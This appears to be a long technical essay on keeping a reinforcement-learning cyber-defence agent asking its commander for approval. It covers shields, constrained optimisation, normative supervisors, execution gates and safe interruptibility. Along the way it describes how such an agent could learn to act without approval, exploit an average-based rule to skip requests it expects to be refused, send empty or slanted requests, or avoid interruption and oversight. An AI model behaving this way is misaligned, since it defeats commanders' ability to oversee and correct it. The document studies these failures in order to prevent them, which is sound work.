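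Once the agent no longer asks anywhere, it gets no replies that could show it the depot is different. Dividing situations more finely helps, but it leaves fewer requests to learn from in each situation. An agent with a separate estimate for every street and hour might learn almost nothing about the channel.

### A commander who stops reading

Jamming affects p, and so does the commander's choice of which messages to read. Suppose the link delivers 90% of exchanges. If the commander answers fewer than about 28% of the requests, p falls below 0.25 and the agent stops sending them. A commander who receives few useful messages might easily read less than that, which gives the agent less reason to send useful ones.

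Economists study this kind of problem with signalling models. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) describes a model in which a sender knows something that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose the agent is the sender and knows how severe an incident is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The commander wants to match the response to the severity, but the agent wants a response that is stronger by 0.1. Exact reports would not be credible because the agent would exaggerate, but a vaguer report can be. A formula in *Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's MIT course (2024) gives two categories in this case, "minor" for severities below 0.3 and "serious" for those above. The commander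 responds to "minor" with 0.15 and to "serious" with 0.65. At a severity of exactly 0.3, the agent would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by choosing the wrong category. If the agent wanted a response stronger by 0.25 or more, no informative message would be credible.

The model always has another equilibrium, called "babbling", in which messages carry no information. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) shows how to construct it. If the commander ignores every message and chooses the best response based on prior knowledge alone, the agent loses nothing by sending messages unrelated to the facts, and the commander is right to ignore such messages. Sobel notes that communication can break down like this even when both sides want exactly the same thing.

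Messages are free in that model, so a babbling sender might keep sending them. *Modes of Communication* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2004) assumes instead that explaining and reading both take effort. The probability that a message gets across is x times y, where x is the sender's effort and y is the receiver's. If either is zero, the other side's effort is wasted, so there is always an equilibrium in which neither side tries. If starting also takes effort, a small drop in one side's interest can make communication collapse suddenly. Dewatripont and Tirole add that first impressions matter when the two sides are still learning how much the other cares, and a mission that began under jamming would make a poor first impression.

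In their model, if the receiver is willing to approve without understanding the message, a sender who doesn't know whether the details would help or hurt its case has no reason to explain them, because they can only lead the receiver to say no. A commander who approves nearly everything might therefore keep receiving requests that contain no useful information.

Recovery would also be harder if the commander stopped paying attention. The agent makes exploratory requests at random, whether the incident is serious or trivial. A commander who judged the channel by how often its messages mattered might ignore them, and more of the agent's requests would then go unanswered even though the link was working. The estimate of 400 incidents assumes that the commander still reads the requests.

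There are good reasons to doubt that the two sides would reach the babbling equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call that equilibrium absurd when the two sides share a language and have no reason to lie. People usually start from the ordinary meaning of a message and then consider whether to believe it. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap‐Talk Equilibria*, give a condition that, under a common assumption, selects only the most informative equilibrium. Dewatripont and Tirole assume that the two sides reach the better equilibrium when there is more than one. In *Communication and Influence*, talking and listening reinforce each other, yet its games have only one linear equilibrium.

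The point about language seems right for Blue-17, whose messages follow a predefined format, so their meaning is unlikely to be lost. But a commander might not open a request even if its meaning would be clear, so the model in which reading takes effort seems closer to this case than the original one. This probably matters most for human commanders, since an automated command node can read a message with little effort. A superior could also order the commander to answer every request. Wolitzky points out that the receiver in the original model cannot commit to a rule of this kind.

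These models describe outcomes that would be stable once both sides reached them, but they don't show that learning agents would get there. A later section on experiments addresses that question.

### Which assumptions the argument needs

The argument applies to an agent that keeps learning while in use, but an agent with a fixed policy might already have learned to stop asking if its training simulated heavy jamming.

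Asking must also involve some loss. Without it, the value of asking would be 6 + 4p, which is never less than 6. Much of the loss in the Blue-17 scenario comes from waiting, so an agent that could do useful work in the meantime would lose less.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies this case with a mathematical model of office tasks. An agent lacks a piece of information and can search for it, ask a person who is only sometimes available, or work on other parts of the task. Its question stays open until the person answers or the agent finds the information and withdraws the question, so the person's absence is a much weaker reason not to ask. In one example, the person is available half the time. Giving the agent one unit of other work makes asking immediately the best choice and raises the chance of an answer from 50% to 75%.

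Their agent avoids the trap partly because it is given how often the person is available. An agent that had to estimate this from its own unanswered questions could still be misled. In their model, every answer is also correct and supplies missing information, and nobody refuses permission.

The example also assumes that the agent considers only the current incident. Suppose the link may have recovered and the agent expects a hundred more incidents. An unnecessary request under jamming loses 0.6 on average, while discovering a restored link gains 2.6 in each later incident, for a total of about 260. If one request could settle whether the link had recovered, it would be worth sending even if the chance of recovery were well below 1%. One request can't quite settle this, but the possible gain far exceeds the loss. Failing to resume requests after the link recovers is therefore a weakness of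 agents that ignore the value of information. But planning ahead would not help with refusals, or with a reward that omits the purpose of asking. In those cases, the better the agent maximises its reward, the more reliably it stops asking.

Taking away the agent's ability to act alone does not entirely remove the effect either. If acting without a reply earned nothing, asking would be worth 10p − 1, so the agent would neither ask nor act once p fell below 0.1.

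An agent may also make fewer requests for good reasons. The robot in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) asks people questions to learn their preferences, and its designers make it stop when the next answer wouldn't be useful enough to justify asking. This is the same kind of threshold as in the example, but the robot reaches it because earlier answers have already told it most of what it needs. Wang and colleagues also find that agents sharing one person ask too often if each ignores the delay it causes the others, so a commander with many agents may want each to ask less. Counting requests wouldn't distinguish these cases from an agent that gave up during jamming. Checking whether the agent asks again when the link is working and it faces a decision that needs approval would be more informative.

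## Theory: limiting what a learning agent may do

The agent in the last example stopped asking because asking earned it less reward and no rule prevented it from acting alone. One remedy is to change what the agent learns from silence, which the next section covers. Another is to leave the learning as it is and restrict what the agent can do. In 1994, Weld and Etzioni had already called for a machine "First Law" to stop software agents from doing harm. Some methods proposed since then only penalize violations, while others make them impossible as long as certain assumptions hold.

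### A penalty sets a price

The simplest method is to subtract points whenever the agent breaks the rule. In the earlier example, acting alone earned 6. A request earned 9 if the commander approved, 5 if no reply came and 1 if the commander refused. Suppose the designers subtract a penalty f whenever the agent acts without asking, leaving 6 − f. If the commander might not reply but would never refuse, any penalty above 1 makes asking the better choice, even if no reply ever comes. A penalty of 2 would then correct the fault that De Lucia and colleagues warned about.

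The penalty fails when the agent has more to gain from acting alone. If the agent can tell that the commander will refuse, asking is worth only 1, so the penalty has to exceed 5. If the malware threatens an important server and acting alone earns 60, the penalty has to exceed 59. The agent treats the penalty the way the "AI henchman" in the legal proposal treats a fine. Designers could set the penalty above the largest possible gain, but they would have to know what that gain is.

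Very large penalties can also make an agent worse at its job. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot to visit coloured regions of a 9-by-9 grid in a set order, without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. A robot with large penalties for unsafe moves never reached the top score, but one with ordinary penalties did. One likely reason is that heavy penalties teach a learner to avoid safe moves that lie close to unsafe ones.

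### A limit on the average

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the limit separate from the reward. A Markov decision process is the standard model behind reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what follows, and the rewards. The constrained version, whose theory Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, adds a cost c. Designers might set c to 1 for each destructive action without a request, and to 0 for everything else. The agent must then

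maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over everything that might happen, γ is the discount from the Q-learning formula, and d is the highest average cost the designers will accept.

A common way to solve this is to turn the cost back into a penalty using a multiplier, λ. The agent maximises its reward minus λ times its cost. The algorithm raises λ while the average cost is above the limit, d, and lowers it while the average cost is below d, but never lets λ fall below zero. The agent is still penalised for cost, but the designers choose only d, and the algorithm finds λ.

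In a small problem with known probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy exactly. An agent that uses a neural network has to estimate its costs from experience. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) presents a method for such agents and proves a bound on how far one update can take the agent over the limit. All these methods assume that some policy meets the limit and that the cost signal records every violation.

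Even if the assumptions hold, a rule about an average lets the agent choose which cases to exempt. Suppose the agent must ask the commander before at least 95% of its destructive actions. The link is perfect, and in 100 incidents the commander would approve 95 requests and refuse 5. An agent that always asks earns 9 for each approval and 1 for each refusal, for a total of 860. If it can predict the refusals, it can act without asking in those 5 incidents, earning 6 instead of 1 each time, for a total of 885. It satisfies the rule exactly, because it asked before 95 of its 100 destructive actions, but the commander never had the chance to refuse the other 5.

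A separate limit for each type of incident would help if the designers knew in advance which types the commander would refuse. Setting d to zero closes the loophole in theory, because costs can't be negative and so an average of zero allows no violations. But an agent that learns about costs by incurring them will commit violations before it learns to avoid them.

### Shields

A shield is a component outside the learner that blocks or replaces actions that would break a stated rule. Alshiekh and colleagues write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for sequences of events. Its operators include G ("at every step") and X ("at the next step"). In one of their examples, a hot-water tank holds 100 litres. The formula G(level < 100) means that the tank must never overflow, and further clauses require the inflow valve to keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

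An algorithm translates the rule into a safety automaton, which has a finite number of states and moves between them as events occur. For the valve, the states record how recently it opened or closed, and any violation leads to an error state. The designers also supply an abstraction, a coarse model of what the environment might do. For the tank, this includes the rate at which water enters through an open valve, between 1 and 2 litres a second.

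The algorithm then treats the problem as a game between the agent and an environment that makes the worst moves the abstraction allows. It finds every position from which the agent can avoid the error state indefinitely, and at each step the shield permits only actions that keep the agent within that set. For example, the shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in during the three seconds the valve must stay open. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it.

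Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rule, however badly it has learned, provided the abstraction covers everything the environment really does. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with events so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next. A crude abstraction therefore makes the shield block actions that would have been safe.

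In the grid world, the computer built the shield in 2 seconds, and only the unshielded robots received negative rewards. A simulated car with a shield learned to drive around a block and never crashed, while an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the experiment. In Seaquest, a submarine video game, the shield prevented every violation and left the score about the same. However, the robot's shield relied on an exact model of the grid, which nobody has for a battlefield network.

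A shield can enforce a required action, such as sending a request, by blocking other actions. The rule can forbid deletion until the agent has sent the request. It can also set a deadline, after which the shield blocks everything except sending the request. The Seaquest shield similarly made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out. Users of Electric Elves, an office system covered in a later section, could set required actions themselves. A rule to ask "eventually" would be useless, because no finite record could show that the agent had broken it.

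A shield can guarantee that Blue-17 sends a request, but not that a reply arrives.

The shield also has to stay on after training. If it replaces a forbidden deletion with a request and the learner is rewarded for the request, the learner may credit the deletion with that reward and keep proposing it. Alshiekh and colleagues see no problem with this while the shield is active. But Blue-17 can copy itself to other devices, and a copy without the shield would act on what the original had learned.

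Another weakness is that, in the paper's construction, the shield permits every action once something happens that the abstraction ruled out. The proof covers only environments that fit the model, so the method counts the game as won at that point. An enemy who could cause such an event could remove the protection, so a shield for Blue-17 would need to respond more strictly to events outside its model.

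### Exceptions and second-best duties

Laws and orders have exceptions, and they often specify what to do after a breach. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues handle both with a normative supervisor, a module that holds a list of norms outside the learner and uses a theorem prover to check which actions comply. The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations, prohibitions and permissions in which a conclusion can be overridden by stronger grounds for another. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes three kinds of rule: strict rules, which have no exceptions; defeasible rules, which hold unless there is evidence to the contrary; and defeaters, which supply such evidence without proving the opposite.

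A defeasible rule might prohibit Blue-17 from deleting a peer's software, and a valid approval from Blue-C2 would create a permission that overrides the prohibition. Another rule might oblige the agent to send a request after every alarm. An order to keep radio silence would defeat that obligation, and a substitute duty would require the agent to log the request immediately and send it when the order ends.

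A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that arises because the agent has broken another one. For example, if Blue-17 has deleted something without approval, it should report the deletion at once. A shield that blocks all unapproved deletions does not cover this case, because its designers assume it will never occur.

The norms are separate from the learned policy, so an administrator can change them without retraining the agent. Neufeld and colleagues point out that building norms into the learning process means training again from scratch at every change. Avoiding this would be valuable in an operation where the rules of engagement change quickly. Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor successfully on variations of the arcade game Pac-Man, whose rules are far simpler than those of a military operation. Someone also has to write the norms in formal logic and connect terms such as "approval"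 to events the software can detect.

Restraining bolts make rules part of what an agent learns. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) takes the name from a device that limits the actions of droids in *Star Wars*. The bolt monitors features of the world that the agent may be unable to observe, tracks the rule with an automaton, and gives the agent extra reward when events satisfy the rule. It also gives the agent the automaton's current state. For example, a robot serving drinks at a party may have no information about the guests' ages, but a bolt with that information can reward it for not serving alcohol to minors.

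The paper's main theorem shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can use the agent's own observations and the automaton's state to find the best policy for the combined reward. That policy may still break the rule, and De Giacomo and colleagues promise conformity only "as much as possible". The extra reward, like a penalty, makes breaking the rule less attractive but doesn't prevent it. If Blue-17 received a bonus of 3 for every request, a refused request would be worth 4, still less than the 6 for acting alone. The paper doesn't cover how large the bonus should be.

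In one experiment by De Giacomo and colleagues, a simulated robot moved around a 5-by-7 grid with three cells in each of seven colours. The bolt required it to visit all three cells of each colour, in a fixed colour order. The robot reached the full score of 21 within an hour of training. Another robot, which could move in any direction and needed only two cells of each colour, reached its full score of 14 within three minutes. The researchers chose time limits long enough for the robot always to find a policy that met the rule. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn such rules, but give little evidence of how reliably it would learn them in a fixed time.

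*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapted restraining bolts to social, legal and ethical norms by penalising violations instead of rewarding compliance. Its case studies include exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations. But *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (AIhub, 2025) explains that designers had to find the penalties by trial and error, and that even an optimal policy might not minimise violations.

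The same team's later version, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) to treat each norm as a separate objective, and lets designers rank the objectives. Neufeld had already used MORL with penalties from the normative supervisor, and reported that the penalties shaped the agent's behaviour whatever their size. Under a strict ranking, no gain on a lower objective can make up for a violation of a higher one.

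It also makes the order of the norms very important. If "avoid revealing your position" ranks above "ask before deleting", Blue-17 might learn from the norms themselves to stop sending requests, because every transmission carries some risk of detection.

### A learner that infers its own constraints

All these methods rely on people to supply the rules. *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee, 2021) presents a cyber-defence agent that can also add its own rules.

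When the learner proposes an action, a solver checks whether any plan could carry it out within the known constraints. If none could, the agent does not execute the action, and the learner immediately receives a penalty and proposes another. Otherwise, the agent executes the action and then checks constraints that depend on the result, such as the loss from wiping healthy devices. Violating these also brings a penalty, but only after the harm has happened. The paper's claim that the design guarantees all requirements is therefore too strong.

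Dutta and colleagues tested the agent on simulated networks of 100 and 200 devices against three kinds of attacker. The attackers reached their goal of compromising half the devices in well under 1% of cases. On the larger network, the check before execution raised the average reward by 17% to 70%, depending on the attacker.

Another module looks for new constraints in the rewards and penalties. If cutting a certain communication link always causes intolerable business losses, for example, the agent infers that it must not cut that link. It infers a constraint only after a fixed number of similar events. The reported results do not measure how often the inferred constraints were correct.

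The agent in the experiments could not learn to avoid contacting its commander, because contacting the commander was not one of its available actions. It could only adjust its alarm threshold, switch detectors on or off, wipe and reinstall devices, or do nothing. If the designers added requests to the commander, the agent could learn to avoid them, because an unanswered request has a downside and no visible benefit. Suppose the module needed ten failures in a row before it drew that conclusion. If replies arrived 10% of the time, there would be a 35% chance that the next ten requests all failed. Requiring more failures would reduce the risk from bad luck, but an enemy that blocked every reply for long enough would still cause the agent to reach the required number.

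Recovery would also be harder than in the Q-learning example, where random exploration eventually produced a successful request. The solver would block the request before the agent could send it, and the learner would receive a penalty for proposing it. The agent would therefore gather no evidence that the link had recovered, and the constraint would remain until someone removed it.

Dutta and colleagues might reply that one unanswered request is not an intolerable loss, and a high enough threshold would prevent the inference. Their design also accepts an administrator's commands as constraints, so designers could include an order to ask before wiping a device. But if the agent then inferred that it must not ask, it could satisfy both constraints only by never wiping anything. It would be safer to prevent the module from inferring constraints on requests to the commander.

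### Gates for language-model agents

Developers have arrived at a similar idea, the execution gate, for agents built on language models, which plan in text and act by calling other programs. The gate checks each proposed action before it takes effect. In *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), the gate converts the action to a standard form, compares it with a written policy and the current state of the system, and then permits it, denies it or defers it for human approval. The program that carries out actions accepts only a signed permit for that exact action, so the agent can't use a permit for one action to carry out another.

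If the check times out or someone uses the kill switch, the gate denies or defers the action. It did so in all 200 of Fatmi's trials, and none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with Blue-17's three-second wait for Blue-C2. But Fatmi works for Faramesh's maker and ran the tests on a single workstation.

One result is also hard to reconcile with the claim that agents cannot bypass the gate. Fatmi defines coverage as the share of attempts that did not lead to execution without a valid permit, and reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation. By that definition, about 7 attempts in 10,000 were executed without one. Fatmi attributes these cases to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests.

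*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) adds six responses to the usual allow and deny: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. An agent's authority comes from a chain of delegation, and each link can pass on only part of what it received. Permissions also expire, so an isolated agent would gradually lose authority, much as Kott and Alberts's criteria for decision rights seem to require. Tallam, who also works for a vendor, argues for the design's main safety properties but does not prove them formally, and has tested the policy engine but not the whole system with a live agent.

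Both designs fail closed, meaning an action goes ahead only with positive authorisation. The NATO architecture instead lets an agent make a "local decision" when a request goes unanswered. In an office, failing closed usually causes only some delay, but a cyber-defence agent can't always wait. Kott writes that designers must balance the risk of harming a friendly computer against the losses if the agent does nothing. One possible compromise, based on Tallam's "narrow" response, is for the gate to reduce a deletion to a quarantine until someone with authority replies.

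A gate should also record why an approval is missing. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a draft standard by Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), provides a common format for tasks, reviews and handovers between people and agents. It requires that a deliberate "I should not decide this" be distinguishable from silence, a time-out or a failure. Such a record would show whether a commander had declined to decide or had been cut off by a jammed radio. The record would not stop the agent from acting, so a gate would still be needed.

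### A rule set for Blue-17

Under a rule set based on these methods, Blue-17 would send a request before any destructive action, wait a fixed time, take only reversible steps if no reply comes, and report afterwards. A shield or gate outside the learner would enforce the rules. The table shows what the agent may do at each stage.

| Stage | What Blue-17 may do | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|
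| No request sent | Observe and take listed reversible steps | It sends a request |
| Waiting | The same | A valid reply arrives or the fixed time runs out |
| Approved | Carry out the approved action once | It finishes or the approval expires |
| Refused | Take only steps that the refusal leaves open | New evidence justifies another request |
| Silence | Take listed reversible steps and queue a report | A valid late reply arrives |

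In the original scenario, Blue-17 could still divert Red-35 into the honeypot at 12 seconds and, if that step was on the list, quarantine Blue-23's software at 28 seconds. It could not overwrite the software 0.3 seconds later. The overwrite goes through a program on Blue-23's device that manages the agent's container, the isolated space in which the agent runs. According to De Lucia and colleagues, that program checks cryptographic credentials before allowing the change. It would be a natural place for a gate that could also require a signed approval from Blue-C2.

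Because the wait is part of the fallback rule, the learner can't shorten it after a run of failures. Choosing its length is still difficult because a short wait can end before good replies arrive, while a long one gives the malware more time to spread.

If the enforcement works and its information is correct, Blue-17 never takes a destructive action without approval, regardless of what it has learned about the value of asking. This also means the enemy can protect malware from deletion by jamming the link, although Blue-17 can still contain the malware.

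The rules do not yet guarantee that Blue-17 keeps asking for approval. Suppose a reversible step earns 4. A request still reduces the reward by 1, so asking earns 9 after an approval and 3 after silence. If replies come with probability p and are all approvals, the expected reward for asking is 3 + 6p, which is more than 4 only if p is above one sixth. Under jamming, with p at 0.1, asking earns 3.6 on average, so Blue-17 would learn to contain the malware without asking. This would break no rule, and Blue-17 might still do so after the link recovered.

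A stronger rule would require Blue-17 to send a request within a fixed time of every serious alarm, whatever it planned to do next. If the learner didn't send the request, the shield would, so the value the learner had come to place on asking would no longer matter. The alarm would have to come from a detector that the learner can't adjust, or Blue-17 could avoid asking by raising fewer alarms. This rule would prevent the failure De Lucia and colleagues described, but the commander, who may already have stopped reading the messages, would receive more of them. An order to keep radio silence would have to override the rule, as in the normative supervisor.

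The shield also needs a yes-or-no answer to whether a step is destructive or reversible. Deleting a file is easy to classify. Diverting traffic looks reversible, but De Lucia and colleagues warn that a false alarm could block legitimate and essential communication, and nobody can undo the effect of a late warning. Legal terms such as "necessary" and "proportionate" are even harder, and temporal logic cannot define them.

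Mazza and Levi (2026) offer a partial answer in *SCOPE*. Their system turns a policy written in plain language into a program that sends small language models a series of narrow questions and uses ordinary code to combine their answers. The system then generates cases in which the program might depart from the policy, has a stronger model label them, and revises the program. Mazza and Levi, who work for a company in this field, report that their system had the highest average accuracy of the methods they compared on four tasks. They accept that the approach gives up formal guarantees. If Blue-17's shield relied on such a program to identify destructive actions, the proof would hold only when the program's answers were right, and the stronger model's mistakes about the law would carry over into the program.

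Finally, requiring an agent to send a request doesn't ensure that the request is honest or useful. Fatmi explicitly leaves the correctness of an agent's intentions outside Faramesh's scope. Blue-17 could satisfy a simple rule by sending an empty message, or one that leaves out the facts most likely to lead to a refusal. With the rewards above, an unanswered request earns 3 and a refused one earns 1, so an agent that expected a refusal would do better if its message got lost.

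Designers could remove that incentive by allowing the same steps after a refusal as after silence, but the commander might have good reason to forbid some of those steps after a refusal. Designers could also have software outside the learner write the request from the detector's logs and choose the route. Blue-17 would then have less freedom to explain an unusual case, but also fewer ways to send a request merely as a formality.

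## Theory: limiting what an agent learns from silence and refusal

A shield can make Blue-17 send a request without changing the low value the learner places on asking. Other methods keep the agent's permissions the same and change what it learns from a failed request.

### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

The best-known result of this type concerns interruptions. A supervisor who keeps stopping a robot also affects what the robot learns. If the robot expects reward from what it was doing, it may learn to prevent interruptions, "for example by disabling the red button". The quotation is from *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s announcement of *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong.

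In one model of safe interruptibility, designers choose what the agent does when interrupted and the probability, θ, that an interruption takes effect. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates the model's requirements. Early on, θ must leave the agent enough freedom to learn, but it should rise towards 1 so that the agent eventually responds to every interruption. The agent is safely interruptible if the policy it learns under these conditions would, in the long run, be optimal without interruptions. Such an agent has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

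Whether an agent has this property can depend on one term in its update rule. The Q-learning formula given earlier moves the estimate for an action towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa, a closely related method, moves its estimate towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, even if the supervisor prevents the agent from taking it. Sarsa uses the value of whatever the supervisor made the agent do.

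Take the commander from the earlier example who answers every request and refuses 60% of them. Split each incident into two steps, so that the agent sends a request at a cost of 1 and then acts, and ignore the discount. The agent always attempts the drastic step, worth 10, but 60% of the time the commander overrides it with a milder step, worth 2. Sarsa values asking at

−1 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.2

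so the agent prefers to act alone for 6. Q-learning values asking at −1 + 10 = 9, so the agent keeps asking, although it really earns 4.2 on average. To learn this it must sometimes get to carry out the drastic step, which is why the result comes with conditions on exploration.

Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by drawing a′ from the agent's own policy instead of using the action the supervisor imposed. In this example, that policy would have chosen the drastic step, so the repaired version also values asking at 9.

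Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to anything that changes an agent's actions, including safety constraints and damaged motors. They proved that the objectives of Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa have the same solution whatever the modification. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward lack this property. They adapt to modifications, so an agent trained that way might learn to hide from its overseer. Policy gradient methods, variants of which developers use to train language models, also lack the property, according to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017).

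This is encouraging for a Q-learning agent behind a shield. The agent would have no incentive to get around the shield as long as each update credits the action it carried out, not the one it proposed. But Langlois and Everitt point out that an agent that ignores every modification to its actions also ignores damage to itself, and makes no effort to avoid it.

### Why silence is different

The protection also depends on how a refusal reaches the agent. In the example, the commander overrides an action. If the commander instead sends a message that the agent reads before acting, the refusal becomes part of the situation s′. The best permitted action there is worth 2, so Q-learning averages over approvals and refusals and again produces 4.2. *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes a similar limit, that the result relies on overriding the agent's action and does not cover an interruption that forces the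 agent to stay in the same state.

Silence can't be turned into an override, because jamming changes how the environment responds to the agent's actions, whereas an interruption, in Langlois and Everitt's terms, changes only how those actions are selected.

Suppose the designers deleted every unanswered request from the agent's experience anyway. The agent would then learn only from answered requests and would value asking at 9 however bad the link was. It would keep asking, but it would also plan as though a reply were certain. It might delay containing the malware because it expected an order within three seconds, and do the same in the next incident. Blue-17 needs to learn that its requests are failing, but it is difficult to allow this without causing it to give up on the channel for good.

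### Estimating the channel separately

The agent could replace its single estimate for asking with two numbers, its estimate p̂ of the probability of a reply and the value a reply adds, which was 4 in the example. It asks when the product of the two is greater than the penalty of 1 for asking. A failed request lowers p̂ but leaves the value of a reply unchanged.

On its own, this makes no difference. Suppose requests are the agent's only evidence about the link, and p̂ moves a tenth of the way towards 1 after each reply and a tenth of the way towards 0 after each silence. The value of asking, 5 + 4p̂, then changes exactly as the single estimate did, so the agent stops asking at the same point and gets stuck in the same way.

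The separation helps when the agent has other evidence about the link. Suppose p̂ has fallen to 0.1 and the agent also exchanges routine status signals with Blue-C2. Two successful exchanges raise p̂ to 0.19 and then to 0.271, which is above the threshold of 0.25. The agent starts asking again without needing to send any exploratory requests.

It also helps when the stakes vary. If a reply about wiping a peer's software would add 40 instead of 4, asking is worthwhile whenever p̂ is above 0.025, so the agent would ask even under jamming. An agent with one estimate for all requests would apply what it learned from a hundred minor incidents to the serious one.

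A status signal shows that the radio works, but not that anyone is reading the requests. An agent that relied on such signals alone would overestimate the chance of a reply from a commander who had stopped paying attention. The agent needs separate estimates of whether messages get through and whether the commander answers those that do, and only real requests provide evidence about the second.

### Probes and what they cost

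A probe is a request that the agent sends on a fixed schedule to test whether the channel works. The learner can't cancel it, however low its estimate of the value of asking has fallen.

In the running example, suppose the agent must send a request in every 20th incident. While the jamming lasts, each unnecessary request loses 0.6 on average, or 0.03 per incident. When the link returns, two requests are usually enough, as before, so the agent resumes asking within about 40 incidents instead of about 400. If one of those two requests goes unanswered, a third is normally enough, and the agent resumes within about 60 incidents.

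Probing loses ten times as much reward under jamming as random exploration did, but it recovers ten times as fast, which is worth the extra loss. After the link returns, the agent that relies on exploration loses 2.6 in almost all of its 400 incidents, a little over 1,000 in total, while the probing agent loses about 100. The jamming would have to last roughly 35,000 incidents before probing lost more reward than it saved. These figures depend on invented rewards and would change with different ones, but if a link is important enough for someone to jam, it is probably worth testing.

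A scheduled probe often coincides with a trivial incident, so the commander receives a question that didn't need an answer. Designers could let the probe wait briefly for an incident worth asking about. An enemy could also predict a regular schedule, so varying the timing around the same average would be sensible. The agent would have to suspend the probes while under orders to keep radio silence.

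Overload is a more awkward problem because it can cause the silence. Suppose a commander has 1,000 agents, each with one incident an hour, and falls so far behind that the agents stop asking, except for probes that total 50 requests an hour. Once the commander catches up and answers the probes, all the agents may start asking again and refill the queue. This cycle could repeat indefinitely. A reply of "busy, handle minor cases yourself" would help, since the agents could then respond to the workload instead of guessing at it from silence.

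### Paying for the request

Probes don't help when an agent knows the link works but still fails to ask because its reward doesn't account for the purpose of asking. Designers can correct this by adding a bonus for every proper request, whatever the answer.

With a perfect link and 60% refusals, the bonus must be above 1.8 to raise the value of asking from 4.2 to more than 6. The bonus affects this choice exactly as an equal penalty for acting without asking would, and it has the same weakness when the agent has a lot to gain from acting alone.

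The two affect the number of requests differently. If the bonus is 2 and the penalty for a request is 1, the agent gains 1 even from an unnecessary request. It could split one incident into five requests, or report incidents that never happened. The reward proposed for AGENTX partly addresses this by crediting only calls that respond to a real attack. Designers could also give the bonus only once per incident, and let a detector that the learner can't adjust decide what counts as an incident.

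### What a refusal should change

A single refusal lowered the estimated value of asking by five times as much as a single silence did. The simplest correction is to skip the update after a refusal. On a perfect link, the value of asking then stays at 9 and the agent keeps sending requests. But it also learns nothing from the refusals and may send the same hopeless proposal the next day.

Designers could instead add 5 to the reward for a refused request, raising it from 1 to 6, the same as the agent earns by acting alone. The agent then loses nothing by asking a commander who might say no. But if designers added 9, a refusal would earn more than an approval, and the agent would do best to propose things the commander was sure to reject.

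It seems better to let a refusal lower the value the agent assigns to that kind of proposal. Suppose the agent can ask to delete a program or to quarantine it. The commander refuses 60% of deletions, which makes that request worth 4.2, but always approves quarantine, which earns 8, or 7 after the penalty for asking. An agent that estimates the value of each kind of request separately switches from proposing deletion to proposing quarantine, and it keeps asking for approval. This is much closer to what a commander would want a subordinate to learn from a refusal. However, it also gives the agent an incentive to describe incidents in whatever way tends to win approval, so someone still has to check the requests against the logs.

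### When asking ought to decline

All these corrections push the agent to ask more, but many designers want it to ask less as it learns. Several theories describe how it can do this safely, and they differ in what they assume about the person who answers.

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that chooses how much autonomy to use for each action. At the lowest of four levels, a person performs the action; at the second, the agent must get approval before acting; at the third, it acts under supervision; and at the highest, it acts unsupervised. The agent learns how likely a person is to approve, reject or override each action, and it keeps these probabilities separate from its costs. It then picks the permitted level with the lowest cost. Under a rule called gated exploration, it must ask a person before trying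 a level it does not yet have permission to use.

In a test of the design, a simulated robot delivered packages around a campus and had to learn which doors and crosswalks it could manage alone. On one repeated delivery, it asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions in the first episode and for none by episode 150, because it had learned where it needed a person. By then it performed 87.5% of its actions unsupervised and left the other 12.5% to a person. Reaching that point took about 275 pieces of feedback.

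Basich and colleagues prove that such an agent eventually settles on the best level of autonomy for every action. The proof requires that people answer consistently, that the pattern of their answers doesn't keep changing, that the agent keeps encountering every combination of situation and action, and that people will permit each level on the way to the best one. The best level depends on human feedback, so an agent with an overcautious supervisor will settle on less autonomy than it could handle.

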